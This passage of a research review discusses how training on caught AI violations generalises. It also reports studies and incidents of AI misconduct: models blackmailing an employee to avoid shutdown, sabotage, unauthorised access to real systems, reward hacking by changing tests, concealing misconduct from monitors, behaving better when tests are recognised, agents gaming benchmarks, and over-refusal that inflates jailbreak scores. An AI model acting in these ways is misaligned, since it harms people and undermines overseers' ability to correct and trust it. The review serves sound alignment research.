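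The early training results are encouraging, but they don't closely match the measurements. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. GRPO alone reached 50.9% accuracy. Adding critiques from a stronger model raised this by 5.5 points, and adding a teacher that saw the solution but no critique raised it by 5.8. The solution-only teacher therefore helped about as much in training, even though its signal had appeared to carry no information at the mistakes. Combining the two reached 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote its own critiques, which suggests that they contribute different things. The study didn't include a training run with critiques of other puzzles, so the placebo control applies to the measurements but not to the gains in accuracy.

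A smaller trial tested critiques on four puzzles that a thinking model had never solved in 64 attempts. GRPO solved one by chance. With critiques, the model solved two of the other three. This was only one run on four puzzles, but explanations of failure ought to matter most when a model keeps failing.

### Learning not to doubt

Giving the teacher a correct solution can also harm the student. Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "maybe" and then check something. A teacher that has the answer doesn't need to check, so it gives such words a low probability. Training then makes the student write just as confidently, even though it lacks the answer.

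*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts how often ten words of this kind appear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 100 difficult mathematics problems. Without help, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens and 183 such words per answer, and was right 30% of the time. When it was shown a full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and 9 such words per answer, and was right 98% of the time.

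They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Training on the unaided answers lowered its AIME 2024 score only from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the confident ones lowered it to 20.2%. Several of the same researchers reported a similar effect in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), where training on correct answers without expressions of doubt lowered two other models' AIME scores from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so those drops amount to two and four problems.

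The confident answers were also much shorter, so the missing doubt might not have caused the drop in accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore ran GRPO while penalizing the ten words expressing doubt, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that losing these words contributes to the drop, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

The same work helps to explain why SDPO did well on some tasks. The chemistry set contains only six types of question, and a model trained repeatedly on the same types has less need to check itself. When trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On competitions outside the training set, SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, and even after training on 14,000 it scored below the untrained model. So a larger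 training set doesn't fix SDPO's poor results in mathematics, at least when the teacher is given solutions.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, isolated the effect of showing the teacher the solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, to match a larger model's token probabilities, and its average score on three competitions rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger model also saw the solution, the student's average fell to 35.0%. When Qwen3-1.7B served as its own teacher and saw the solution in that role, its average fell to 30.8%. At points where the student reconsidered its reasoning, the larger model's signal favoured words such as "wait" if it had not seen the solution and penalised them if it had.

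The harm was smaller when the teacher saw only the final answer instead of the full solution. It also depended on how long the student could reason. When Kaur and colleagues limited answers to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained students did as well as the original models or better. They fell behind only when they had room for long reasoning.

Critiques may avoid this problem. In the puzzle experiments by Maniparambil and colleagues, the teacher's first choice with a critique was a word of self-correction at 24% of the tokens they examined after a mistake, compared with 8% elsewhere. With a correct solution, the figure was 5% in both places.

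### Agents and error messages

Most of these audits gave the teacher a worked solution, which someone can write without seeing the model's attempt, whereas an error message comes from the failure itself. Only the programming retest by Adhinarta and colleagues included error messages, and there the teacher often saw a successful attempt as well. The audits therefore give strong reasons to doubt SDPO's reported gains in programming and OPSD's in mathematics, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model can learn from a description of its own mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues' tape-reading programs remain a counterexample, since the model did much worse there without the diagnoses of its failures.

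The benefit of extra information also holds up under stricter controls on agent tasks. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, changed the household game ALFWorld so that finishing a task revealed a secret key, and the score depended only on submitting the key. Qwen3-4B scored 98.1% with just the key in its prompt, but training with a teacher that saw only the key taught it nothing. A teacher that saw a full record of the right task helped a great deal, even when the record ended in a wrong key. A record of another task with the correct key gave only about half the performance. The gains therefore depended on the content of the record, and a teacher's own score was a poor guide to what it could teach.

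Combining such records with GRPO raised the success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from 85.0% to 95.1%, and on a customer-service benchmark from 48.3% to 55.0%. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps, the difference was only one point. These figures are for the best of several settings. The records came from GLM-5.2, a stronger model, and plain GRPO had nothing comparable, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model's skill.

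Very little of the gain seems to have come from failures. The most useful information was usually a full record of a success. Zou and colleagues also tried checklists written by comparing a success with one of the student's failed attempts. When combined with GRPO, these checklists did worse than the full records. Records of the student's failures changed the teacher's probabilities more than records of its successes did, but were far worse to learn from.

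Failures were more useful for choosing which records to show the teacher. Zou and colleagues had a judge mark the mistaken steps in failed attempts, then measured how much each candidate record lowered the probability of those steps relative to other steps at the same point in the task. Records that lowered it more tended to produce better students in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the relationship was very weak in some. When they used this measure to choose among the student's own successes, the trained model was 5.1 points ahead of one trained on randomly chosen successes after 40 updates, but the lead had disappeared by the end of the third pass through the data.

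## Whether penalising observed violations changes behaviour more widely

Suppose a developer catches the purchasing agent overspending 1,000 times and trains it until it stops. The agent may have learned to respect any limit a user sets, to respect only price limits on shopping sites, or to behave well only on tasks that resemble those where it was caught. All three rules fit the 1,000 cases, so good behaviour on those cases can't show which rule the agent follows. Constrained training has the same limitation, because its multiplier responds only to measured violations.

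Training on caught violations is still useful because they are mistakes the model actually makes, and users benefit as soon as it stops making them. Cursor fixed Composer's invalid tool calls this way. If the caught cases are varied enough, many narrow fixes might also combine to improve behaviour more widely.

The main objection is that a model trained on cases like those in a test will probably do well on the test however it behaves elsewhere, so the developer can no longer use the test to judge its wider behaviour.

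### Training against the blackmail test

Anthropic has tested models in fictional dilemmas that tempt them to misbehave. In one, a model reads company emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe several attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They measured how often the model did each and averaged the three rates.

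The researchers first had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation. For a second version, they told the model to think carefully about ethics and honesty while it wrote its responses, then removed that instruction before training. In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faced a difficult ethical situation, and the assistant gave advice.

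| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22 |
| Dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15 |
| Dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3 |
| Dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19 |

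On these tests, training on the larger set of dilemmas worked as well as training on the advice. But in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct, training on the dilemmas didn't reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data's subject, however. Claude rewrote every response in the advice set to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and the advice barely helped without that rewrite. The dilemmas had only the temporary instruction about ethics, so better responses may explain part of the advice set's advantage on the audits. The first two rows of dilemmas also suggest this, since the model behaved well in both sets and only the reasons it gave were different.

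This was also mostly training by imitation. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give no separate figures for penalising the bad responses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on cases that resemble violations than about penalties in particular.

Anthropic used the dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those later models also differed in other ways. A talk on interpretability, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's scores. The model scored 0% on misalignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

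### Teaching the model what kind of AI it is

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When Claude had to act as an agent in a dramatic situation, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

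If that diagnosis is right, a developer could change those expectations without showing the model any blackmail. The researchers trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well and explain their decisions. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were designed to resemble the tests. Training on a large mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

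OpenAI got a much less encouraging result with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, the second was trained on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

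On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies of the model ranked in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and on agent tasks all three were indistinguishable on average. The copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs even scored better than the one trained on documents about good AIs on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

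The two results conflict less than they seem to. In OpenAI's blackmail test, which was one of the exceptions, the copy trained on good examples did behave better. Anthropic also used different documents, with more about the AI's character and reasons, and followed them with training on chat and harmlessness. But OpenAI's tests show that a method can reduce blackmail and change little else, so a lower blackmail rate is weak evidence of a general improvement.

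Reinforcement learning on good conduct may change behaviour more widely. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), describes an OpenAI experiment that trained one model on 95% ordinary reinforcement-learning data and 5% conversations chosen to exercise traits such as honesty and willingness to accept correction. A control model was trained with the same amount of compute on only the ordinary data. In one scenario, a user wants to write about curcumin as a treatment for Crohn's disease but can't find a study the model cited. The model should withdraw the claim instead of inventing another citation.

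Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, summarise the outcome as broad improvement on several alignment benchmarks. They reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including gains in subjects left out of training. The effect was much weaker on two newer models, perhaps because they had less room to improve or needed better data.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, has since judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalises better than direct practice on the test, but most training could still generalise poorly.

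### Ten failures and the tests left out

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes the most systematic case for training against measured failures. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour, and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw their test questions.

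Chen and colleagues then tested three kinds of carry-over:

- A separate benchmark for the same failure, hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten.
- Conversations of up to five turns in which another model tried to provoke the failure. The chosen method was safer for almost every failure and length of conversation.
- Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Repeating the training on these preserved the gains on the hidden benchmark.

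This is good evidence that training against a measured failure can do more than fit one test. But the hidden tests measured the same failure as the visible ones. They show that a model trained to be less deceptive on some benchmarks is less deceptive on another, but not whether it is also less likely to blackmail someone. The researchers also didn't check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

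Using several benchmarks mattered because gains on one did not reliably carry over to others. When one team optimised a single test of prompt injection, in which text from a tool or document tries to give the model instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On three prompt injection tests it hadn't optimised, the figures were −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4%. Three other teams each successfully optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, but their winning methods changed the average score on the other jailbreak benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

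A model can also score well on a single jailbreak test by refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

The winning method for deception used pairs of passages that resemble Winston's near misses. One passage might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the other that Canberra is. The model learned to correct the first and continue the second. If it had seen only false statements, it could have taken a similar shortcut and learned to contradict whatever it read. This method closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. Like most of the others, it trained the model on its own good answers instead of simply penalising bad ones.

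Better benchmark scores didn't always mean safer conversations. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method only to 5.7. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method to 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these failures, so it is unclear whether the safety benefit levels off as benchmark scores improve.

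The agents sometimes deliberately tried to fit the test. Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in ten of these the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark. None became a reported result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a similar problem in other automated research, where agents often raised a score that did not reflect the purpose of the task.

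Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had chosen the data by repeatedly running that same audit. The result shows that a developer can improve a measured score with few examples, but it is much weaker evidence that the two models are almost equally safe.

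### How one violation leads to others

Bad behaviour can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, as when a model told to fix a program changes the tests so that the broken program passes. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* reported that when a model learned such hacks in production training environments, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. Presenting the hacks as acceptable during training reduced this wider misbehaviour.

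Independent work supports both findings. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment on other tests rose at about the time that models learned to hack, and did not rise in models that never learned. That correlation alone doesn't show what caused the spread. But models trained with inoculation prompting, which uses prompts that describe hacking as compatible with good behaviour, scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to hack.

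So the same violation had different effects depending on how training framed it. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is the sort of assistant that breaks rules, while a model that has permission to cheat learns only how to pass the tests. A developer who rewards the purchasing agent for splitting a $52 order into two payments under $50 may therefore also be teaching it to break rules in other situations.

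The framing seems to protect against emergent misalignment only when it accompanies the act. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this belief, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably, but, as the paper's full title puts it, this training "does not inoculate against emergent misalignment". A model's statements about a rule can therefore be a poor guide to how training on that rule will change the model, which is a reason to check the effects of constitutional documents by observing the model's behaviour rather than by asking it.

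Inoculation reduces the harm a hack does to a model's behaviour elsewhere, but it does not remove the hack. Penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal its misconduct instead of giving it up, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025.

### Train on it, test with it, or repair the environment

A developer who catches a violation can use it in three ways, and the first use can spoil the second.

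Training on the violation is the quickest remedy. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak, where the tested case is more or less the whole problem. They advise against it when the violation is a symptom of something broader, because the training removes a warning sign. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, draws the same lesson from their results. If the purchasing agent's overspending came from a general disregard for instructions, training on overspending would remove the easiest way to notice that disregard.

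Keeping the violation for testing preserves that sign, but the developer then has to improve the behaviour by other means, such as training on advice or on different kinds of limits, and the agent may go on overspending until one of them works. A small test is also weak evidence, since an agent that passes 60 independent cases without a violation could still have a true violation rate of nearly 5%. A test becomes less reliable with repeated use even if no model trains on it, because developers who keep choosing the version that scores best are fitting it indirectly. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they relied on the conversations for the final test.

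Repairing the environment makes sense when training or deployment caused the violation or made it possible. The environment may reward the wrong thing or leave out a type of situation. Kutasov and colleagues made one such repair without using any blackmail cases. They added more varied instructions, along with descriptions of tools the model didn't need, to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests. The model then improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, though the effect was small.

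The hard part of repair is finding the cause. If Anthropic suspects a particular training environment, it trains with and without that environment and compares the results. This takes extra runs and can show that the suspicion was wrong. Lindsey's team now also examines models' internal activity to work out what led to particular incidents.

Some violations need more than one response. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model that had deliberately been given internet access also took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning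 and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the configuration would have prevented the first incidents but not the one in the Institute's test, and it would not have changed the models.

For the $52 order, the developer might first check whether the shopping site showed the delivery charge before payment. If it didn't, a penalty would punish the agent for something it couldn't have known. If it did, the developer could train the agent on other limits, such as a delivery date or a list of approved suppliers, and use the price limit only as a test. An agent that then stayed under $50 without training on prices would show some sign of having learned to respect limits.
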